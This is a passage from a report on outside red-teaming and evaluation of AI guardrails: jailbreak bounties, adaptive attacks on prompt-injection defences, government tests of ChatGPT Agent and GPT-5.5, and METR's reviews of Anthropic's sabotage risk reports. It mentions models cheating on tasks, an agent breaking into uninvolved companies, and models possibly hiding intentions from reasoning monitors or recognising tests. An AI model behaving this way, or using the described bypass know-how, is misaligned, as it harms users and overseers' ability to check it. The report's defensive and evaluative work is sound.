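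| UK AISI | Open internet access without monitoring designed for the test | Now requires a reason for internet access; is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable as intended |
| METR | Stolen key; an internal access point exposed by accident | Spent more on security |

Outsiders can't easily confirm most of these changes. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that Irregular gave no dates, did not name anyone responsible for the fixes and provided no way to verify them. He also noticed that Irregular had given three different explanations for the clash of names. UK AISI gave exact counts and times, and said it planned to have METR independently review the incident.

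Supporters of outside testing can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from one of the company's own tests, so keeping outside testers away would not have prevented that kind of accident. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, which the accidents exposed while most customers were still using models with their guardrails on. But the companies that Claude broke into had never agreed to take part in the experiment, and testers who put strangers at risk need stronger containment than those who risk only their own computers.

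In October, NIST and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that, under these practices, organisations should expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and should begin a test only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment.

A faulty environment can also distort the measurements. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. A model that fails an exercise for that reason may look less capable than it is, and its developer may then choose weaker guardrails. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that customers should be able to find out, even months later, whether their tests ran on a faulty configuration. Without that right, a developer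 could keep citing a test in its safety case after the tester had learned that the result was wrong.

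## Whether outsiders find failures that developers miss

Even a rushed or faulty outside test can be worth running if it finds weaknesses that the developer doesn't know about. Published studies usually report what the developer had claimed and what the outsiders found, but they seldom report whether the developer already knew about the failure, which may be new only to the public.

### Twelve defences, tested again

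*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to re-test 12 defences that other people had designed. Some guard against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent serve the attacker instead of its user. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

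Two defences that add cues to the model's instructions let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% of attacks adapted to each defence. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, let through 2% of the standard attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. A filter called PIGuard did better than most defences, but 71% of the adaptive attacks still succeeded against it. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences. They compared the participants with an attacking program on a subset of cases. The program succeeded in 69% of these cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

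The designers had made their own tests too easy, though probably not on purpose. Many used a fixed list of attacks that had worked on earlier models. A defence can do well on such a list because its designers trained it on similar examples, but a real attacker has no reason to stick to the list. Other designers used programs that search for new attacks, but they ran existing ones with little computing power and didn't adjust them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues write that success on fixed tests "provides only a false sense of security", and that defences with near-perfect scores on public tests are often among the easiest to break.

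These results are weaker evidence about the guardrails on ChatGPT or Claude. Most of the 12 defences came from research papers, and only one, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The attackers had no limit on computing power, and they could see the confidence scores of the filters they attacked. They were testing whether anyone could break each defence at all, so their success rates don't measure how long a criminal would need.

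The testers were also only loosely outsiders, since three of the five main contributors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Any developer with similar staff could run the same attacks on its own defences, and the paper encourages designers to try, because they are often in the best position to find the weaknesses. So the paper is strong evidence that weak tests create false security, but much weaker evidence about who should run better tests.

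### Government tests of released products

Tests of commercial products address this question more directly. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser and a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model responded safely to between 98.7% and 99.6% of known jailbreaks, depending on the subject. But when a web page tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it out, the model alone resisted 67% of the time. OpenAI's staff and several cybersecurity organisations had attacked the product during development.

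CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had early access to OpenAI's agent and attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unreported flaws. They would have let an attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked in about half of CAISI's attempts. CAISI had at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

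OpenAI calls the flaws "novel", so it presumably hadn't known about them. The cybersecurity organisations had apparently missed them too, which suggests that being an outsider wasn't enough to find them. CAISI's team combined experts in ordinary computer security and in AI agents, and the attack required both kinds of knowledge.

The UK AI Security Institute spent longer on OpenAI's biological guardrails, testing them from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer. OpenAI let it test unreleased versions of the guardrails, read the monitoring models' reasoning and use an account that the system wouldn't ban. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Some concerned settings that let harmful material in or out without any filter checking it, a kind of mistake that testing the filter alone would miss.

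OpenAI hadn't claimed that these guardrails were perfect. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that, by the company's own figures, training the model to refuse prevented bad answers for 88% and 97% of the inputs in two test sets, and the monitor scored 84% on another. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks before the launch, that 16 of the attacks (about one in seven) exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that red teams also found seven universal exploits. OpenAI therefore knew that some attacks would get through, and the institute added specific ways to get past the guardrails.

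Few criminals could have found all the failures that the institute did. OpenAI points out that the institute's special access exposed some that an ordinary attacker would have had much more trouble reaching. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and its attempts set off many warnings that would normally have led to a ban. A developer still has good reason to fix such failures, since attackers improve and a leak could give them the institute's knowledge.

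The GPT-5.5 test in spring 2026 is harder for OpenAI to explain away. OpenAI released the model in April, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes targeted red teaming for hacking and biology, feedback from nearly 200 early users, and what the company calls its strongest set of safeguards. The UK institute's specialists developed a universal jailbreak in about six hours. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including tasks that the model carried out as an agent over many steps.

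Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI supplied those requests itself, so the company can't say that the institute and its own engineers disagreed about what counts as misuse. OpenAI then updated the guardrails several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. People who heard that OpenAI had responded to the test might reasonably have assumed that someone had confirmed the fix.

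The six hours do not include the time the institute's staff had already spent learning from attacks on OpenAI's guardrails, which they had been carrying out for nearly a year. A newcomer might have needed weeks. Even so, six hours is very short compared with the effort OpenAI now puts into its own tests. For GPT-5.6, the next model, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

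The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), an article from the New York Times, reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. This is more informative than any single break, because an institute that finds gaps in every model can't be leaving out models that passed. The article doesn't define "major", so the gaps may vary a lot in seriousness. The institute later defeated classifiers that had withstood a long campaign of human red teaming.

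Outsiders can also get a different result by running a slightly different test. Astra attacked none of the honeypots in OpenAI's tests, yet in simulations by AISI it made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because a model may make such attacks in some situations but not in others. Still, a customer who had seen only OpenAI's result would have expected the new model to behave better in general.

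### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can also look for weaknesses in a developer's arguments rather than in its filters. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR reviewed three arguments in which Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models was very low. Two were about sabotage by the models, and the third was about the danger that a model could automate scientific research, including AI research. METR agreed with the conclusion every time but found significant weaknesses in the evidence.

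| What METR reviewed | Time from first documents to final draft | Main weakness METR found | Examples of what METR took on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About ten weeks | The models might hide bad intentions without writing anything suspicious in their reasoning | Estimates of how much computing power had gone into training |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Three weeks | Anthropic's tests might miss bad behaviour, partly because the model could recognise them | Anthropic's own check of training environments that an automated scan had skipped |
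| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | About seven weeks | The case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees | Summaries of conversations in which employees changed their answers |

In the first review, a question from METR led Anthropic to correct a mistake. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may stop doing so, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will then miss them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

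This is probably the clearest case of an outsider finding something the developer didn't know. Anthropic already had the evidence but looked for it only after METR had questioned the first answer. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team was reviewing the same report around the same time, but it isn't clear whether that team raised the same point. If it didn't, METR's review had an advantage over an internal one that is hard to attribute to extra effort alone.

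METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one volunteer by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, though one interview is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff would say.

For the second review, METR could compare Anthropic's account with its own tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR used different set-ups for the two models. In a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more than 10% of the time. METR considered these problems minor in themselves, but worried that if Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, it could also have missed something worse. METR also said it would have been less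 confident that the risk was low if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

The third review centered on the employee survey. Anthropic had asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Initially, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that one of the five had never given a direct answer. The accurate result was 15 people who thought it unlikely and one missing reply.

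A worse problem was that the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand, so the survey would have looked just as reassuring if all 15 had put it at 40%. METR also noted that people may feel pressure to give the safer answer in a conversation. It had no particular reason to think this had happened, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

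METR said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research. Anthropic had published the employees' first answers in its system card but misinterpreted them, so METR found a flaw in the reasoning rather than a hidden danger. A reader who trusted Anthropic's argument would have been right about Opus 4.6 but would have trusted the method too much, and Anthropic might have used that method again on a more dangerous model.

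These reviews examined the risk judgements that a developer uses to choose its guardrails, but none tested a guardrail by attacking it.

### What rivals and readers noticed

A rival developer is an unusual outside tester because it has the skill to run difficult tests and no wish to flatter the other company. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the outer filters switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with simulated misuse than its own Claude models or OpenAI's o3. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted its jailbreak tests less well than o3 and o4-mini did.

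Each company found weak spots in the other's models. But each had probably used its own tests to improve its own models, which would give those models an advantage on those tests. Neither set of results shows how many of the weak spots the other company already knew about.

Outsiders who can't test a model can still read what its developer publishes. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, examined the reasons OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave for concluding that their models weren't too dangerous. He found that they usually gave scores without saying what score would have changed their minds. OpenAI, for instance, reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of its four biology tests. The company concluded that o3 was close to the threshold for dangerous capability but hadn't crossed it, and didn't explain why such high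 scores fell short.

He also collected cases in which the developer's tests seemed to have understated what its model could do. Meta had concluded from its tests that a model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the success rate on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's test couldn't have shown that. Google DeepMind found and corrected a similar problem itself by giving its model several attempts at each task instead of one, which raised a score from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

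Stein-Perlman calls his examples of poor testing "cherry-picked" because the companies publish too little for a systematic study. Reporting has changed since his criticism in June 2025. For example, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* gives much more detail about safeguards. But *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of reports from later that year, still found that developers disclosed little about some aspects of their chemical and biological tests.

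### Independence or effort?

Outside testers may be less likely to publish their results when they fail to break a chatbot than when they succeed. Some do publish failed attempts, as when four firms found no severe jailbreak of Astra. But no one keeps a public count of outside tests that found nothing new, so it's impossible to say how often a developer should expect an outsider to find a serious flaw.

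Secrecy can also hide failures. The UK institute keeps much of its research private, and Anthropic had the right to veto METR's two reviews from 2026 but didn't. If a developer had blocked an embarrassing review, the public might never have heard of it. The published record may therefore overstate or understate outsiders' success.

It is also hard to tell whether outsiders find more flaws because they are independent or because they add more hours of testing. Suppose a company's staff attack a filter for 1,000 hours and find 20 flaws, and an outside team then finds five more in another 1,000 hours. The staff might have found the same five if they had continued. Several of the outside teams also had rare skills, and the UK institute employs former OpenAI and Google staff whom a developer could in principle hire back. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most evaluation reports omit the testers'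 backgrounds, conflicts of interest and kind of access. Without those details, readers can't tell why a particular outsider found flaws that the developer missed.

On this evidence, outsiders have repeatedly found failures that the developers' published tests didn't reveal. In at least two cases, the flaws CAISI found and the question METR raised about training, the developer seems not to have known. The evidence that outsiders found these failures *because* they were independent is much weaker. This matters for policy because a law requiring developers to test more could replace outside testing only if the outsiders' advantage comes from effort rather than independence.

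No published experiment seems to have separated the effect of testers' independence from the effects of their skill, time, pay and access. One could do so by giving the same finished guardrails, frozen for the test, to two teams equal in those four respects. One team would work for the developer, while the other would answer to somebody else and could publish its findings. Before testing began, the developer would deposit a sealed list of every weakness it already knew about. Judges who didn't know which team had found each flaw would then rate its severity.

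The developer could add a third team, made up of employees who had never worked on the guardrails, to test whether being new to them is enough to find flaws their builders miss. It would have to repeat the experiment over many releases, because one exceptional hacker could determine the result of any single round. If the outside team kept finding more serious flaws than either group of employees, the most likely reason would be its independence.

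Comparing the lists would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. Suppose the employees find 40 flaws and the outsiders find 20, with ten in common. The employees have found half of the outsiders' flaws, so perhaps they have found half of all the flaws, which puts the total at 80. Together the teams have found 50, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

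The true number would probably be higher. The formula assumes that the two teams find flaws independently, but some flaws are easy for anyone to find, and testers who learned from the same papers tend to look in the same places. Even so, a developer could start with just the sealed list at its next release. The list would cost very little and would show which of the outsiders' findings were new to the developer.

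## How failed tests change guardrails

Finding a flaw in a guardrail doesn't protect anyone until the developer fixes it. Several people have to act to get from the discovery to a working fix, and if any of them doesn't, the guardrail can stay as weak as it was before the test.

### One jailbreak, from discovery to disclosure

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak, a way to get a model to answer almost any question about growing a dangerous pathogen. She sends the developer the full conversation, the model version and her account settings. An engineer then tries to reproduce the attack. He runs it many times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time, and records how often it works.

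Someone also has to rate the severity of each failure, which determines how much other work the engineers drop to fix it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic does this in its test programmes. A grading program compares the jailbroken answer with an answer from a model without guardrails. The attack counts as successful on that question if the jailbroken answer contains at least half as much of the harmful detail.

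The engineers next look for the cause, which may lie outside the filter. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early set of classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (roughly a hundred words) reach the participant afterwards, so retraining the classifier would not have fixed the problem.

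The quickest repair is a patch that blocks the tester's exact attack, but an attacker can often get past it with small changes. With more time, engineers can generate thousands of variations of the attack and retrain the filter to recognise the whole class. Sometimes the filter doesn't receive the information it would need to recognise the attack, and engineers have to redesign the system.

After a repair, the engineers run a regression test to check that old attacks still fail and that biology students can still get help with their homework. The original tester, or preferably someone who knows nothing about the repair, then attacks the new version. Finally, the developer warns other companies whose models share the flaw and tells the public once it is safe to do so.

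Developers often don't learn that their guardrails have failed a test. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

A fix may also go without a re-test. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the UK AI Security Institute, says in The Star that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". A company's report that it has fixed a flaw is weaker evidence than a second attack that fails. For GPT-5.5, the configuration problem kept the institute from repeating its attack on the final version.

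### Repairs after government testing

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of what Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI had found in their guardrails. The institute's own statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is short and refers readers to the companies for details.

The testers attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard Claude against requests about weapons, both before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the fixes varied in scope. Anthropic patched a weakness that let attackers escape detection entirely. In response to attacks that disguised harmful requests, it improved its detection of disguised requests in general. A universal jailbreak exposed a problem that patching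 would not have solved, so Anthropic restructured the whole system. The testers also built a program that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one, and Anthropic was still working on its response at the time of publication.

OpenAI says some of the British institute's reports led to engineering fixes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to extra training for its classifiers. The two teams met about once a week, and after each round of fixes the institute attacked the system again. OpenAI also kept the universal jailbreaks that had got past its monitors and used them to test later versions. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the full system substantially stronger than before.

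Neither company published figures from before and after these repairs, so readers can't tell how much each one helped. NIST (2025) called them "concrete security improvements", but its own staff at CAISI had taken part in the work. The accounts are more believable because they are detailed and include Anthropic's admission that one repair was unfinished. They are good evidence that outside attacks led to changes in the guardrails, but weaker evidence of how long those changes stayed effective.

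### From ten minutes to seven hours

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a rough measure of progress. It draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose guardrails it had tested. The answers it obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no guardrails.

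Jailbreaks have become harder to find, at least in one comparison. The AI Security Institute attacked the biological guardrails of two leading systems, which it did not name, released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a public attack against the earlier system, but more than seven hours and a new attack against the later one. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

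Two systems and one kind of misuse are too little evidence for that broad a claim. The older system was also still vulnerable to a publicly available attack, so its developer's neglect may explain part of the gap. However, the seven hours were expert time, and the institute expects a novice would have needed far longer.

Other comparisons show that the headline figure is a poor guide to guardrails in general. In the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said his team needed about five hours to break one model's protections against biological misuse but about ten minutes to break its protections in other areas. Among the latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes for one company's to five hours for another's. He calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

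In a public competition that the institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan, differences in the models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and training. The same effort could presumably strengthen their other guardrails too.

A developer can't repair the guardrails on a model after publishing its weights. Users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any filters, and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host.

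It isn't clear whether attack times have kept rising. The AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in 2026 took about six hours, but it was for hacking, so it isn't directly comparable to the seven hours for biology. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attacks are mostly automated, expert hours may no longer be a good measure of the resources they require.

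### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published enough about its Constitutional Classifiers for readers to follow this guardrail through several rounds of failure and repair. The classifiers are trained on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The list might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. When attackers find a new gap, engineers can change the list and generate new training examples.

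Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. Over two months they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak would have earned its finder up to $15,000.

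None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a filter that blocks so many requests is bound to stop many attacks.

Anthropic then expanded the list of harmless topics, adjusted the thresholds and trained classifiers that need less computing power. The new version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

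In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying over a week. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another came close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

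The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. A grading program told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a would-be weapon maker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. On the other hand, hobbyists needed only six days to find what the invited testers had missed in two months of attacks on the stricter prototype.

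Anthropic offered another bounty on an updated version of its classifiers before releasing it, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Attackers eventually found four universal jailbreaks in that generation of classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the design. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the model's answer without access to the request. The second could therefore miss an answer that looked harmless alone but gave dangerous information to someone who knew the question. The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request.

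The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious flaws, but it cost 50% more to run. Anthropic therefore added a cheaper classifier that passed only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the final version, this first check is a simple calculation on the model's internal activations, and it sends about 5.5% of conversations on for a closer look.

| Version | Attacks by people | Universal jailbreaks found | Refusals | Computing cost |
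|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active participants; more than 3,000 hours | None | About 44% of traffic | Too high for general use |
| Retrained version, early 2025 | Automated tests only | None | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | 23.7% on top of the model's own cost |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 participants; about 3,700 hours | One, and one borderline | No figure | No figure |
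| Last generation before the redesign | 695,000 queries | Four | 0.073% of traffic | 100 (baseline for the rows below) |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | One, after 100 hours | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty; experts outside it found some | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, January 2026 | 198,000 queries; about 1,700 hours | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

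Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version uses about 1% as much compute as running the model, and refuses 87% less often than the version from early 2025. The redesign itself reduced refusals by much less, because the last generation before it already refused only 0.073% of traffic.

The final version may also be harder to break, but this is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the last generation and one in 198,000 queries against the final version. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would have produced an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities. Even if the new system were no stronger than the old one, testers would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming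 the queries were independent. The difference between the final version and the two-stage version could easily be luck. The testers also attacked different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments partway through.

The two-stage version is the best example of how relying on a bounty alone can create a false sense of security. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, although only in a footnote.

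Even a successful jailbreak may give an attacker worse scientific help than the model normally provides. When Anthropic applied two of the successful techniques to a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. But Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find techniques that reduce performance less.

### From red-team results to a safety case

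A developer still has to decide whether a guardrail with known weaknesses is good enough. UK AISI recommends starting with a precise requirement. For example, "the guardrails must stop users from getting help with cyberattacks" is a claim that a tester can prove wrong, unlike a rule for users such as "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks." The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

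The institute then asks for a plan with several kinds of protection. Some stop users from getting harmful help, and others keep dangerous people from using the model at all. "Maintenance safeguards", such as the repair loop, keep the other protections effective as attackers learn. To gather evidence, the developer can attack the separate parts and the whole system, run fixed sets of questions, and have outsiders run tests or review the results. The developer should also show the finished safety case to outside critics.

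For a biology filter, such a safety case might run as follows:

1. A person without scientific training must not be able to get detailed help with growing a pathogen.
2. Experts needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts set off many alarms.
3. A novice would need longer, and the developer would ban the account before he succeeded.
4. Nobody is sharing a working jailbreak that he could copy.
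5. If one appears, the developer will find out and close it within three days.

When a test fails, the developer can see which line is now false. If experts break the next version in ten minutes, the second line is false, and the developer needs a better filter or fewer users. If a jailbreak turns up on a public forum, the fourth line is false but the second may still be true, and the outcome depends on how fast the developer responds.

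Sharma and colleagues give a simple way to turn test results into an estimate of risk. They assume that making a weapon takes a series of steps and that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If he needs a detailed answer every time, his chance of completing 20 independent steps is 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. His chance of completing three is better than one in five. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent because the same trick works on all of them, so his chance could be close to 100%.

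This is why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by that choice and argued that a jailbreak that works on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The calculation supports both sides, because partial jailbreaks matter less for a long and difficult project but a great deal if the attacker is an expert who needs help with only two or three steps.

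The argument can also account for how quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks. Suppose a new jailbreak appears 30 days after the developer fixed the last one, and the fix takes three days. The guardrail is then open for three days out of every 33, or 9% of the time. If the fix takes a day and a half, the figure falls to 5%. Making jailbreaks twice as hard to find, so that each appears 60 days after the last fix, would have the same effect. For many developers, responding to reports faster is probably easier than building a filter twice as strong.

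The three days have to include the time before anyone at the company reads the report. If the report sits unread for 12 days, the guardrail is open for 15 days out of 45, or a third of the time. Even 5% may be too much for the most dangerous requests, since a patient attacker can wait for one of the roughly 12 openings a year.

### Bounties and disclosure programmes

On 2 September 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, published joint advice on collecting such reports from the public. The institute's *From bugs to bypasses* considers how far ordinary cybersecurity methods can help with AI guardrails. According to Professional Security, the advice draws partly on the institute's experience of judging a Gray Swan competition.

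Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the recommendations. A developer should tell participants what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before opening the programme, and make each report easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving every conversation a unique number that the tester can copy into the report. The two agencies warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that opening a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They leave some hard questions open, including how to judge severity when nobody knows where a customer will use the model.

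Anthropic's permanent bounty for biological jailbreaks follows part of this advice. Participants can send reports at any time and get free access to a model with the same classifiers as the company's most advanced one. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. However, the company decides what qualifies using an internal scale and its "sole criteria and discretion", and participants may not reveal a flaw without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

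Two experienced testers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), think this is still one of the better programmes. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they write that only Anthropic and OpenAI offered a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

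Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty program because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields, and it prefers that people report them through the feedback buttons in its products. Anthropic's experience partly supports this reasoning, since it published its redesign about 11 months after the public challenge. But in the meantime Anthropic patched individual flaws, which it could do only because testers had reported them. Testers need more than a thumbs-down button to explain how a universal jailbreak works.

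Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some companies would rather not know about dangers in their models. A written report of a danger could help people who later sue the company for negligence. No one has shown that xAI ignored the email for this reason, and an overworked safety team would explain it just as well. But the incentive to avoid such reports exists, and it is strongest for the most serious flaws.

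There has been some improvement in cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that helped with hacking. Anthropic later opened a channel where anyone can report such jailbreaks without signing a secrecy agreement. Testers aren't paid, but they can warn other affected companies and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The company also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks.

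A shared channel like the one Longpre proposed now exists in an early form. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. The tool can pass on a report quickly, but the developer still has to read it and act.

### Learning to pass the known test

A developer may repair only what testers check. Davies's team needed five hours to get past a model's guardrails in one area and ten minutes in another, which is consistent with this. Focusing on biology may be sensible, since biological weapons could kill far more people than most other kinds of misuse. But the result for biology doesn't show how well the guardrails work in other areas.

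Regression tests create a similar problem. OpenAI's monitors should keep getting better at catching the universal jailbreaks that the British institute found, because OpenAI uses those jailbreaks to improve the monitors. A rising score shows that the monitors still catch known jailbreaks, but it is weak evidence that they would catch new ones.

Developers can guard against this by keeping some attacks out of training. Sharma and colleagues tested their retrained classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data, and the guarded model refused more than 95%. Cunningham and colleagues ran a stricter test, using only attacks by people whose work had never entered the training data. But when they combined two classifiers, they chose the weighting that did best on that same test, so the test became part of the design. The harm was probably small, because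 equal weights did almost as well.

The AI Security Institute's November 2026 case study, *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, describes how the choice of attacks in a test can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. Davies expects attacks to become more complex, because his team has developed better methods each time the defenders improved.

Developers should keep the old attacks for regression tests and have people who did not find the original flaw re-test the guardrail with new questions and different tools. They would have to pay experts to spend days attacking a guardrail that may turn out to be sound. They have good reason to do so, because experts broke the two-stage classifiers after bounty participants had failed to.

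## How much access and freedom to publish assessors need

A tester who attacks a repaired guardrail needs enough access to understand the results. If she can only type requests and read the answers, she can't tell whether a filter blocked her request or the model refused it, and she won't learn if the developer runs a weaker version of the guardrail for one large client. Her contract may also let the developer remove parts of her report before anyone else reads it.

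### Testing a model from the outside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access an assessor can have. With black-box access, the assessor sends requests to the model and sees only its outputs. White-box access adds the model's inner workings, such as its weights and activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, including its code, training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

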